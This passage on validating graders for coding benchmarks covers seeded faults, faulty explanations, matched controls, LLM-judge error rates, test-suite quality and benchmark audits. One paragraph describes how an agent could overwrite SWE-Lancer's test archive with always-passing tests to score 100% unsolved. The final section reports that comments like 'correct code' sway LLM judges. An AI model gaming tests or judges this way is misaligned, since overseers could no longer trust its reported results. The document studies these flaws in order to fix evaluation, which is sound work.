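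| `a[mid] <= x` (this is C′) | x occurs in the list | 1% | 65% |
| `while lo != hi` | never | 0% | 0% |

The fault in C′ is the subtlest of the three when the numbers come from a wide range, but one of the easier ones to expose when the range is narrow, because x is then likely to be in the list. Any subtlety figure should therefore be reported with the distribution of inputs. The distribution also affects how many random inputs it takes to find a failure. With the wide range, 100 inputs would miss the fault in C′ 37% of the time, whereas a handful would almost certainly find it with the narrow range.

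Kiele and colleagues use a similar measure, the share of the extended tests that a faulty program fails. For faults written with access to the tests, the median was roughly 10–30% depending on the model, about the same as for faults written without access. Knowing the tests helped the models write faults that those tests missed, but it didn't make the faults clearly subtler in general.

Once the faults have been graded, specificity can be reported separately for those that fail on, for example, more than half of inputs, 5% to half, and less than 5%. This scale measures how hard a fault is to catch for a grader that runs the code. It may be a poor measure for a judge that reads the code, because the faulty line in a program that never stops can be harder to spot than the one in a program that fails on a rare input. The type of change is also worth recording.

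### Spoilers

A seeded fault can come with clues unrelated to whether the program works. If a grader uses these clues, its specificity on the test set will be too high.

Comments are the most obvious source of clues to the bug. A language model asked to write a bug may add a comment explaining it. An existing comment can also reveal the bug. For example, if C had the comment "keep elements equal to x" beside its comparison, C′ would contradict it. The simplest remedy is to remove all comments from both the changed program and its control, unless the benchmark counts them as part of the explanation.

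Formatting is another problem, because a model that rewrites the whole function may rename variables, change the spacing or drop blank lines. Every wrong program then has the model's style, while every control has the original author's. It is safer to copy only the changed line into the original program and run both versions through the same formatter. Kiele and colleagues' prompts also forbade complete rewrites, obvious crashes and arbitrary "magic numbers", all of which make a planted bug easier to recognize.

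Adding harmless edits to the test set shows whether a grader is reacting to the editing itself. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* did this with 332 correct programs that GPT-4-turbo had already accepted. For each program, the researchers made a faulty version with a rule-based tool and an equivalent version with changes such as renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the equivalent Java programs and 36% of the equivalent Python programs. Some of these rejections may be ordinary inconsistency, but the judge would probably have rejected a fair number of the faulty programs even if it hadn't noticed the fault.

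In E+C′, the explanation and the code necessarily disagree about what happens when the middle element equals x. If the edit also renamed `lo` to `left` while the explanation still mentioned `lo`, a grader could reject the submission because of the mismatched name alone.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, found a clue of this kind in his own test set of simulated customer-service runs with seeded faults. In 75 of the faulty runs, the agent refunds the full price of an order when it should have refunded less, but tells the customer the lower amount. A judge that sees every step can notice the mismatch without checking which refund was authorized. When a language model ran the agent instead, all 20 of its replies about refunds gave the amount it had paid.

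### Do results on seeded faults carry over to natural ones?

*Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben et al., 2026) applied the method to class diagrams, which show the main concepts in a software system and how they are related. The researchers kept each diagram's written description fixed and introduced one of 11 kinds of fault into the diagram, much as E+C′ keeps the explanation and changes the code. Six judges (three models with two prompts each) then compared each diagram with its description and listed any problems. Across 547 faulty diagrams, they found 82.4% of the seeded faults on average. They found 97.8% of added attributes that belonged to an unrelated subject but only 62.3% of missing attributes, so the overall figure depends heavily on the mix of fault types.

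To compare this with performance on natural faults, annotators checked 428 problems that the judges had reported in ten unaltered diagrams. The share of valid reports correlated at 0.62 with the detection rate for seeded faults, and the two measures ranked the judges the same way in 11 of 15 pairs. This is weak evidence, because with only six judges a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in five. Pooled over both prompts, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.3-codex found almost the same share of seeded faults (86.6% and 87.1%), but only 35.5% of GPT-5-mini's reports on the unaltered diagrams were valid, compared with 63.7% for GPT-5.3-codex. A judge that reports many problems is more likely to report the seeded one. The comparison also leaves out any natural faults that the judges failed to report.

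Matched controls reveal this kind of overreporting. Mohammadi made 300 faulty runs by changing one step in correct ones, then subtracted the share of controls that a judge flagged from the share of faulty runs it flagged. One judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, saw only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged 34–76% of the runs containing four types of fault that don't affect the reply. But it saw the same text for the controls and flagged them just as often, so it hadn't detected any of these faults. A smaller model flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 correct runs in the set.

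The 14-billion-parameter model did far better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones. Mohammadi then had the same model run the agent for 60 episodes. A rule-based checker found 13 of them faulty, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. In a rerun of the test, the step-checking judge had caught 44 of 50 seeded early stops (88%), but it caught only 6 of these 13 (46%). The seeded runs always ended with the agent saying it was looking into the matter, whereas the seven natural cases the judge missed ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution. Thirteen episodes from one model is a small sample, but the drop is too large to put down to chance alone.

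The results for code judges point the same way. GPT-4-turbo rejected at least 88% of the seeded faults in Java and 97% in Python, but it accepted 50% of the naturally wrong Java programs and 35% of the Python ones. Taking its verdicts on correct programs into account as well, with the equivalent rewrites as the correct programs for the seeded test, gives these values of J:

| | Seeded faults | Natural submissions |
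|---|---|---|
| Java | at least 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Python | 0.61 | 0.11 |

Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the programs. They seeded faults only into programs that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had correctly accepted, which were probably easier to judge. Some of the natural failures also stemmed from unclear requirements, which no judge could have resolved from the text. GPT-4-turbo is also an old model, so the gap may be smaller for current judges. Until someone measures the gap for a particular judge, testers shouldn't assume that its specificity on seeded faults matches its specificity on real submissions. Adding real wrong programs to the test set and reporting their results separately would measure the difference.

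## Building cases with a faulty explanation and correct code

Cases like E′+C need the same kind of small change as E+C′, but in the explanation instead of the code, and they are harder to label.

1. Start from a submission with a sound explanation and a program known to be correct, such as E+C.
2. Copy the program byte for byte. Comparing checksums of the two copies catches even a stray space.
3. Change one claim in the explanation, and nothing else.
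4. Find a valid input on which following the changed explanation literally gives a wrong answer. Store the input, that answer and the required answer. If no such input turns up, discard the case.
5. Keep the original submission as the matched control, and have the grader judge both versions separately.

In the search problem, the change turns E into E′. The stored proof is again the list [1, 3, 3, 5] with x = 3, for which following E′ gives 3 but the correct answer is 1. As before, it is best to remove any comments from the program first, because a comment that fits the original explanation will contradict the changed one.

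The scoring rule determines whether the label depends on the code or the explanation. If only the code counts, the label is "accept", which is wrong if the program has a hidden fault. A grader that rightly rejected the program would then seem to have made a false rejection. If both parts count, the label is "reject" because the explanation is faulty. A hidden fault in the code wouldn't change that label, but the case would no longer reliably test whether the grader notices the fault in the explanation.

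### Kinds of faulty explanation

All the examples below accompany the correct program C, and the inputs use the list [1, 3, 3, 5].

| Kind of fault | Example | Result of following it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong algorithm named | "Store the first position of each value in a hash table and look up x. If x is missing, return the length of the list." | x = 4 gives 4 instead of 3 | faulty |
| False claim about a boundary | E′: "If the middle element is less than or equal to x, continue to its right." | x = 3 gives 3 instead of 1 | faulty |
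| False reason for termination | "Keep the middle element in the range either way. The search still ends, because the range shrinks at every step." | x = 3 never ends | faulty |
| Wrong running time | "In the worst case, the search checks every element." | correct for every x | usually sound |
| Explanation of another task | "Return a position where x occurs, or −1 if it doesn't occur." | x = 4 gives −1 instead of 3 | faulty |

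An explanation is labeled faulty, as defined earlier, if a competent programmer who followed it would write a program that fails on some valid input. An explanation that names a different algorithm from the one in the code is not faulty for that reason alone, since a scan from the left also solves the problem.

A false reason for termination may also be harmless. Suppose an explanation has all the right steps but adds that the search ends because both ends of the range move inward each time. Only one end moves at a time, but a programmer who followed the steps would still write a correct program. The same applies to a wrong running time, unless the benchmark asks for an analysis of speed or the claim would lead the reader to choose a method that is too slow. Cases with harmless errors are worth including, labeled "sound", because they show whether a grader rejects explanations for such errors.

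An explanation that leaves something out is usually incomplete rather than faulty. If E didn't mention that the search keeps the middle element as a candidate when it moves left, most programmers would work that out. Harmless omissions are so common that they are worth recording separately from false statements, much as Xue and colleagues had annotators assess completeness and logical consistency separately.

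Faulty explanations can be graded by subtlety the same way as faulty programs, because following E′ gives a wrong answer on the same inputs as C′. The hash-table explanation fails when x is missing and some element is larger than x. This happens on 90% of the random inputs from the wide range in the previous section and 30% of those from the narrow range.

Knowing which faults occur naturally also helps. Zhang and colleagues, who collected the 1,023 pairs of reasoning and code discussed earlier, sorted the problems behind failed programs by cause. They attributed 40.1% to faults in the reasoning itself: misreading a stated requirement, overlooking an unstated one such as a boundary condition, or planning the steps badly. The last category includes redundant steps, which wouldn't make an explanation faulty here. Another 53.6% came from the task, for example a request to sort that didn't specify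 the order. Such problems are unsuitable for building cases because nobody can say which explanation is right.

### Showing that the code is correct

Passing a finite set of tests can't prove that a program with unlimited possible inputs is correct. Even the extended tests in the study by Kiele and colleagues missed dozens of real faults, so a program needs stronger evidence than passing tests before it can serve as the correct code in a case.

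A good first check is to compare the code with a brute-force solution, a program so simple that its correctness is easy to see, even if it is slow. For the search problem, the brute-force solution checks the elements from left to right and returns the first position whose element is at least x, or the length of the list if it finds none. The tester runs both programs on many random inputs and investigates any difference. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025), which tests whether language models can find inputs that break faulty programs, includes an example in which two versions of a program run on small random inputs until their results differ. Someone who hasn't seen the code being tested should write the brute-force solution from the problem statement, because otherwise both programs may contain the same misreading.

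Random inputs can miss rare failures, so the next step is to check every small input. There are 3,234 combinations of a sorted list of up to six numbers from 1 to 5 and a value of x from 0 to 6, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. C′ already fails on the list [3] with x = 3.

For C, 5,151 runs are enough to extend the check to every sorted list of up to 100 elements, whatever numbers it contains. The program uses the elements only to test whether each is less than x, and the required answer is the number of elements that are, so a sorted list of n elements has only n + 1 distinct cases.

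If C were written in Java with `int` variables, it would pass all of these checks but could still fail on lists of more than about a billion elements, because `lo + hi` can exceed the largest value an `int` can hold. Python's integers have no such limit.

A proof covers every list length. The proof for C shows that, throughout the search, every element before position `lo` is less than x and every element from position `hi` onward is at least x. Both statements are true at the start because there are no such elements. If the middle element is less than x, so is everything before it, because the list is sorted, and `lo` can move past the middle. Otherwise, everything from the middle onward is at least x, and `hi` can move to the middle. Each step removes at least one position from the range, so the loop must end. When it does, `lo` equals `hi`, and that position is the right answer because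 it separates the elements less than x from the rest.

Tools such as Dafny and Lean can check proofs like this mechanically. This is feasible for short functions with a precise specification, but rarely for a change to a large software project, which may also lack a brute-force solution. The accurate label for such a change is "no failure found", with a list of the checks.

### Showing that the explanation is faulty

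An explanation can't be run, so a tester has to work out what following it would produce. For E′ and a short list, the tester can do this by hand, because E′ has the same steps as C′.

A more systematic way is to have a programmer turn the explanation into code without seeing the original program, then compare the result with the brute-force solution. The programmer has to follow the text even where it seems wrong. A language model may be a poor substitute because it may repair the fault without reporting it. Zhang and colleagues think this is how models write correct code after faulty reasoning.

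Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, automate part of the work with what they call document testing. A language model writes tests based on a comment, which then run on the code the comment describes. In one of their examples, a comment claims that a function raises an exception when a parameter isn't positive, but the function returns a "not a number" value. A test that expects the exception fails, which exposes the false claim.

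Normally, such a failure shows only that the comment and the code disagree. In a case like E′+C, the code is known to be correct, so the failure also shows that the explanation is wrong, provided the test represents it accurately. A person should check that it does, because the model may have misread the explanation.

Some claims can't be tested this way. Another comment in the same study implies that a function supports every compression method on a list, but the developers' own comment names only four, and the function's code doesn't show this restriction. Claims about why an algorithm works are also hard to test unless they change what the reader would write.

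Automatic checks for consistency between comments and code can't replace this work. Kang and colleagues tried nine existing techniques on 141 comments written by GPT-3, and none had a statistically significant relationship with the comments' accuracy. Newer models may do better, but using one to label the cases would be circular if the cases are meant to test a similar model as a judge.

### Two labellers and the disputed cases

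Even with a stored input, someone has to decide whether the literal reading is fair. At least two people should decide this independently, without knowing which explanations have been altered. They should see the problem and the explanation but not the program, since working code might make them read the explanation too generously. It also helps to ask for specific evidence, which for the search problem could be the first false sentence and an input that shows it is false. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), the three researchers who labelled failed reasoning each identified the exact program statement where the reasoning first went wrong.

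Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues had two groups of experts label 262 samples, and their kappa was 0.82. Four students and researchers then labelled the other 551, with two people labelling each sample, and their average kappas were all above 0.7. The two labellers in *ReCode* reached 0.769. Both studies settled disagreements by discussion.

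When testing a grader, it is safer to remove disputed cases. If two careful people disagree about an explanation, a grader's verdict on it can't fairly count as a mistake, and settling the disagreement by discussion may only show who argues better. Kang and colleagues similarly recorded whether each judgement was unambiguous, and they tested the nine techniques on only the 141 of 180 GPT-3 comments that met this standard.

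Removing disputed cases also makes the test easier, because they tend to be subtle. Testers should report how many they removed and could publish the grader's acceptance rate on them separately, without counting those verdicts as errors.

### Faulty explanations written by a language model

Changing explanations by hand is slow, so researchers often have a language model do it. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tests whether models follow their own stated reasoning, which requires thousands of flawed reasoning passages. It inserts a flawed passage at the start of a model's reasoning and checks whether the model's later reasoning and answer change coherently.

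For the coding tasks, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 a problem and told it to restate the problem, then introduce at least one critical error: a logical fallacy, a miscalculation or a misunderstanding of the task. The error had to be subtle enough for a quick reader to miss, and the rest of the reasoning had to build on it confidently. The model also had to stop before giving a complete program. The researchers gave o3 three handwritten examples to follow, and it described each flaw in a separate note.

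GPT-5 then read each passage with its note and checked that the reasoning was coherent, contained a believable error and led to a specific wrong answer. It rejected 482 of the 1,343 coding items (36%), compared with 12% of the items for the other six tasks. The instructions may explain part of this difference, because o3 had been told to stop before completing the program, but GPT-5 had to reject reasoning that didn't lead to a single wrong answer.

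Finally, trained graduate students reviewed a sample of 70 items, with two reviewers for each. Coding again did worst. Judging from the published figures, both reviewers approved four of the ten coding items, both rejected one, and they disagreed on the other five. This sample is tiny, and the reviewers were also judging whether the error was believable. But GPT-5 had already removed a third of the coding items, and the reviewers could read the note describing the flaw, so the check by GPT-5 is not enough to establish a label.

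Han and colleagues relied on reading to identify faulty reasoning and did not require an input for which the reasoning gives a wrong answer. Requiring one would make their method more suitable for cases like E′+C. The model should also change one claim in an existing sound explanation instead of writing a new one. When o3 wrote its passages from scratch, it often opened with "Okay, let's see", so a judge could tell them from ordinary explanations by their style.

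Faulty explanations can also come from models' natural mistakes. When Kang and colleagues had language models write comments for existing Java methods, about a fifth of GPT-4's comments and a third of GPT-3's contained inaccurate statements. A tester could ask a model to explain verified programs and keep the faulty explanations. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes, so the tester would have to label more explanations to find each usable case.

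### Separating content from style

If a grader accepts correct code with a correct explanation but rejects the same code with a faulty explanation, it may have detected the false claim, or it may have responded to a change in wording, length or tone. Controls that use the same code can distinguish these possibilities.

| Explanation submitted with C | Code only | Both parts required | What it controls for |
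|---|---|---|---|
| E | accept | accept | the starting point |
| E reworded, still sound | accept | accept | reaction to rewording |
| A sound explanation of a scan from the left | accept | accept | reaction to any disagreement with the code |
| E′ | accept | reject | the case itself |
| None | accept | reject | reaction to having any explanation |

As an invented example, suppose the code-only rule applies and a judge accepts 95% of submissions like E+C, 91% with the reworded explanation, 62% with the faulty one and 88% with none. The faulty explanation lowers acceptance by 33 percentage points, but rewording alone accounts for about 4, which leaves about 29 for the content. The judge is also more accurate with no explanation than with a faulty one. Under the rule that requires both parts, a submission without an explanation should be rejected, so the no-explanation control is useful only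 for the code-only rule or a separate code mark.

The reworded explanation should match the faulty one in length and confidence. If a model wrote the faulty version, the same model should write the reworded one, with the same style instructions. Rewording can also introduce a fault. For example, the seemingly harmless change from "less than x" to "not greater than x" turns E into E′. Reworded explanations therefore need the same checks as faulty ones.

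Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, used controls of this kind to test LLM judges, adapting CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language systems. Of their 2,400 altered answers, 516 had changes that shouldn't affect the score. Some were meant to make an answer worse, but people had recognized the changes as harmless. The others were paraphrases by Gemini 1.5 Pro, and people checked a sample. The answers covered general writing, facts, instructions and reasoning, but not code.

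The table shows how often GPT-4-turbo's score stayed the same after each kind of change. A good judge would have low figures for the errors and a high one for the harmless changes.

| Prompt | Factual error | Reasoning error | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 67% | 22% | 83% |
| Score and justification | 54% | 25% | 71% |
| Justification, score and rubric | 73% | 33% | 96% |

The rubric made the judge steadier on harmless changes but less responsive to errors. Testing only harmless changes or only errors would have shown just the benefit or just the drawback.

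Llama 3 70B had the opposite problem. When it had a reference answer to compare with, it gave a perfect score to no more than 5% of the answers with errors and only 13% of the harmless variations. Doddapaneni and colleagues concluded that it was a strict grader that rarely gave full marks.

Newer judges can be very steady when a change is harmless. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that makes both harmful changes and harmless ones, such as changes to tone, expressed confidence and length. In one test, judges decided whether the answer and reasoning for a school mathematics problem were correct. Harmless changes altered the verdicts of GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less than 1% of the time, but the two judges caught only 41–68% of the harmful changes. Some of the misses may not be mistakes, because the tool's harmful changes include breaking a formatting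 requirement, which wouldn't make a mathematical answer wrong.

The results also depended on which model made the changes. Switching from one model to another shifted the measured reaction to harmless changes by an average of 0.5 percentage points across the tests, but shifted the detection of harmful changes by 7.5 points. It is therefore worth having more than one model write the faulty explanations.

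Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested a small judge on medical conversations. A language model wrote one response meant to satisfy a grading criterion and another meant to violate it, and Qwen2.5-7B judged them separately. Their 493 usable pairs gave these results:

| | Violating response accepted | Violating response rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Satisfying response accepted** | 107 | 186 |
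| **Satisfying response rejected** | 88 | 112 |

The judge got both verdicts right in only 186 pairs (37.7%), compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each response. It got both wrong in 88 pairs (17.8%). Its sensitivity was 59% and its specificity 60%, for a J of 0.20. Some of these mistakes may be labelling errors, because the model that wrote the responses was also small and the researchers checked the pairs only by reading them. The result is weak evidence about larger judges or about code, but it shows why a tester should look at both verdicts in each pair.

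Bagaria and colleagues also found that a classifier could predict the judge's verdicts from the grading criteria alone, without the responses. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two verdicts, was 0.80–0.88, when guessing would give 0.50. Some criteria are harder to satisfy, which may explain part of this. A tester could use a similar classifier to check whether style gives away the faulty explanations, training it on the wording of faulty and sound explanations, without the problems or the code, and testing it on explanations for problems not used in training. If it could tell the two kinds apart, a judge might be able to do the same without understanding them, and the explanations would need rewriting.

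## Test suites as graders

A test suite ignores the explanation, so it must give E+C and E′+C the same verdict. The same is true of E+C′ and E′+C′. Submitting these pairs is still a quick way to check the software that extracts the program from the model's answer. That software could extract a code fragment from the explanation by mistake.

If only the code counts, a good enough test suite can be the whole grader, because even a persuasive explanation can't get a wrong program accepted. If the benchmark marks the code and explanation separately, the suite can supply only the code mark. If both must be right, even a perfect suite isn't enough. It accepts every case like E′+C, where the explanation is wrong but the program is correct, so its specificity on those cases is 0.

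This weakness rarely shows up in ordinary submissions. Of the 1,023 pairs that Zhang and colleagues collected, only 25 combined incorrect reasoning with passing code. If the test results are right and the reasoning and the code must both be correct, the suite wrongly accepts those 25 out of 838 submissions that should be rejected. Its specificity is then 97%, and the benchmark score is 20.5% instead of 18.1%.

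### Measuring a suite's own mistakes

A suite can also fail correct code or pass incorrect code. *UniCode* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a framework that generates new programming problems and their tests, measures this with two quantities. "Correctness" is the share of correct programs that pass every test, and "coverage" is the share of incorrect programs that fail at least one. Under the code-only rule, these are sensitivity and specificity. In software testing, though, "coverage" usually means the share of a program's lines that the tests run.

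The sorted-list problem shows the difference. Suppose a suite searches the list [1, 3, 3, 5] for 0, 2, 4 and 6, none of which it contains. The table gives the suite's verdicts on six programs, first as it is, then with a search for 3 added, and then with the further addition of a very long list and a tight time limit that the problem never mentioned.

| Program | Deserves | Absent values only | With x = 3 added | With unstated time limit added |
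|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| C with `while lo != hi` | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Scan from the left | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| C′ | reject | accept | reject | reject |
| C with `lo = mid` | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| C with `hi = len(a) - 1` | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| **Sensitivity** | | 3/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| **Specificity** | | 2/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |

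The first suite has 100% line coverage of C′ but misses the fault. Its specificity of 2/3 also depends on which wrong programs are in the set. If every wrong program were C′, the specificity would be 0.

Adding a test to a suite can only turn acceptances into rejections, so it cannot lower specificity or raise sensitivity. Sensitivity stays at 1 if every test is fair and every expected answer is right, but tests written by language models often do not meet these conditions.

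Zheng and colleagues get the expected answers by having a model write a brute-force solution and several faster ones. They discard any fast solution that disagrees with the brute-force one on small inputs, then take the majority answer of the remaining solutions on large inputs. If there is no majority, they either have another model choose between the two most common answers or drop the input. On 80 existing problems, each with about 200 solutions already labeled as passing or failing, the resulting suites accepted 94.5% of the correct programs and rejected 86.0% of the incorrect ones, for a J of about 0.81. With majority voting alone, without the brute-force check, the suites accepted only 86.7% of correct programs, partly because the models' solutions often shared a flaw.

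Zheng and colleagues also tried suites of different sizes on 48 problems with 960 solutions:

| Tests per problem | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.9% | 77.0% | 0.749 |
| 25 | 95.8% | 81.4% | 0.772 |
| 50 | 94.0% | 87.5% | 0.815 |
| 120 | 91.7% | 90.0% | 0.817 |

Going from 50 tests to 120 catches more wrong programs but rejects more correct ones, and J hardly changes. A correct program can fail because the expected answer is wrong, the input breaks the problem's rules or the time limit is too tight. Some programs labeled "correct" may also have faults that only the larger suites expose, in which case the suites are better than these figures suggest.

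### The same tests on good and bad code

Another way to check a suite is to run its tests, unchanged, on code that should fail. *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) did this with coding sessions at Meta. Its system reconstructs a written specification from a developer's conversation with an AI assistant, then has another agent rebuild the code from that specification alone.

Two of the system's graders check the rebuilt code. One runs test commands that a language model extracted from the conversation. The other uses "verification conditions", questions that a language model writes about what the code should do, such as whether it counts a failed read separately from a failed delete. An agent answers these questions by examining the code.

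The researchers ran both graders on four versions of the code for 72 tasks, though a few runs are missing for the three altered versions. The table shows how often each grader accepted the code.

| Code | Test commands | Verification conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% |
| About half of the change removed | 42.4% | 47.0% |
| Before the change | 58.0% | 0% |
| Code from an unrelated task | 51.4% | 1.4% |

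Code without the developer's change passed the test commands more than half the time. Many of these commands existed before the change, and some only check that the project builds. Tasks had only 1.5 commands on average, so this result is weak evidence about benchmarks with large suites. Code with only part of the change passed less often, probably because removing half of a change tends to break the build.

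The verification conditions were far better than the tests at recognizing old or unrelated code, but no better at catching partial changes. Some of the partial code may have been correct, since nobody checked that the removed pieces mattered. The tasks also include refactors, which reorganize code without changing what it does, so the old code should pass any test of behavior.

The researchers kept only tasks whose original code had passed both graders, so the 100% in the first row doesn't measure sensitivity. Before that selection, 72 of 81 tasks (89%) had passed. Problems with the tests or their setup caused all nine failures. Four sets of commands needed software that the test environment lacked, three had missing or nonexistent tests, and in two tasks the developer's change had deleted the only test file. These are almost certainly false rejections, because the original code had already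 passed the company's own checks and been merged.

Some benchmarks use the second of these controls to select tasks. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* keeps a task only if its new tests fail on the old code and pass after the real developers' change. A submission that does nothing can't pass such a suite, but an incomplete fix still might.

### What audits of benchmarks have found

Zhu and colleagues based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on their experience with such problems. A benchmark can fail by lacking "outcome validity", which means that a positive result indicates success at the task, or "task validity", which means that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability in question. For test suites, the checklist covers whether someone has verified the tests and measured their quality, whether the inputs include edge cases and all relevant variations, and whether repeated runs give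 the same result.

It also checks whether the inputs can affect the result. For example, the function relu(x) returns 0 for every negative number, so a thousand random negative inputs test it no better than one. The suite of absent values for the sorted-list problem has a similar flaw.

The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, seven in task validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its random inputs but not the inputs' shape or memory layout, so it overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

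SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the archive's contents without the password. An agent that replaced the tests with ones that always pass could score 100% without solving anything. Mismatched cases wouldn't reveal this flaw, because they measure only the original tests.

Even a small share of false acceptances can affect a ranking. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work on SWE-bench Verified that found wrong patches passing on 5.2% of tasks, which made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect.

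OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) looked mainly at the opposite mistake. In the audit, published in February, at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious defects in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One task asks a tool to read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentions. A correct solution that calls the function something else fails.
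- In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the task didn't ask for. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

These percentages apply only to the 138 problems that OpenAI selected, though The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. That share of 138 is about 82 defective problems, or 16% of the full 500, plus any among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. Selecting problems that a model often fails also makes the audit likely to find tests that reject correct code. It would tend to leave out problems whose tests are too weak, because those are easier to pass.

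Overly strict tests also affect some models more than others. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description didn't explicitly mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. A model trained on the real fix can pass a test that a better programmer who hasn't seen it would fail.

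OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks to be broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. These counts are 27.4% and 34.1% of all 731 tasks, assuming that the 445 unflagged tasks are sound. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

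The defects included strict tests, missing requirements and misleading task descriptions. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description specifies one space, but the hidden test requires two. This audit also looked for weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Even careful reviewers can therefore disagree a lot about how weak a suite is.

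Neither audit measured sensitivity or specificity, because both counted defective tasks rather than wrong verdicts. These counts can be very different. The best models must have passed many of the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, because they had already scored 80.3%. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be 73% by the agents' count and 66% by the engineers'. Some of the broken tasks had weak tests, and in others a model may have guessed or remembered the missing details. Measuring sensitivity would require running several programs known to be correct through each suite.

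Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should come with a record of such checks, including audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked solutions and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Publishing the hidden requirements would be especially useful for building cases, since someone labeling a program needs to know whether it broke a requirement of the problem or only one that the tests assume.

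### Combining tests with a judge

When the code and the explanation must both be right, the natural design is to run tests on the code, have an LLM judge assess the explanation, and accept a submission only if it passes both. A submission that fails the tests is then rejected, however persuasive its explanation. If the benchmark adds up weighted scores instead, a high mark for the explanation can make up for failed tests.

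Suppose the suite performs like the one from UniCode, accepting 94.5% of correct programs and 14% of wrong ones, and a hypothetical judge accepts 90% of submissions like E+C and 40% of those like E+C′. If their mistakes are independent, the pair accepts 5.6% of the E+C′ cases and 85% of the E+C cases. It therefore accepts far fewer wrong programs than either grader alone, but also rejects more correct ones.

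The two graders' mistakes may well not be independent, since both can miss a subtle fault. If the judge accepts every wrong program that the tests miss, the pair accepts 14% of the E+C′ cases, the same as the tests alone. It is therefore safer to run the combined grader on the cases than to multiply the two error rates.

In cases like E′+C, the code is correct and should pass the tests, so only the judge can detect the mismatch. But a faulty suite that wrongly rejects C can make the combination of judge and suite look better than it is, because the combined verdict on E′+C will be "reject", which is correct, even if the judge missed the mismatch. The matched control, E+C, reveals this because the suite will reject it too.

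A judge can also help check the tests. When a program fails a test, a judge or a person can check whether the problem statement requires the expected answer for that input. For C′ and x = 3, the statement clearly requires 1. For the scan from the left, nothing in the statement justifies the time limit, so the test should be removed. The judge doesn't need the submission's explanation for this, and withholding it prevents a persuasive explanation from getting a fair test removed.

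## How language-model judges of code respond to the accompanying text

A test suite only runs the code, but an LLM judge usually reads the explanation too. The judges in this section had to assess only the code, so any consistent difference between their verdicts on E+C and E′+C, or on E+C′ and E′+C′, would show that the text influenced them.

### Comments that change the verdict

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, measured this influence using comments inside the code. They chose 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one incorrect program per problem. People had written all the programs, and the incorrect ones ran but gave wrong answers. The researchers removed the original comments and altered each program in six ways without changing what it did.

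Six judges assessed every version: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1. All were prompted to reason about the code before giving a verdict. The table shows GPT-4o's results for Python, with J calculated from the two rates.

| Change to the program | Correct code accepted | Wrong code rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% | 0.478 |
| The comment "correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% | 0.432 |
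| A comment that an expert wrote it | 84.6% | 60.8% | 0.454 |
| A comment that a beginner wrote it | 79.6% | 71.0% | 0.506 |
| Two or three comments that misdescribe the task | 60.5% | 82.5% | 0.430 |
| Variable names of 24 random letters | 87.3% | 55.4% | 0.427 |
| An unused function at the top | 77.7% | 67.2% | 0.449 |

The comment "correct code" made GPT-4o accept more programs, both correct and wrong, while the misleading comments made it accept fewer of both. J, which measures how well the judge tells correct programs from wrong ones, was almost the same in the two cases and not far below its original value. The text therefore changed how readily the judge accepted programs much more than it changed the judge's ability to tell them apart.

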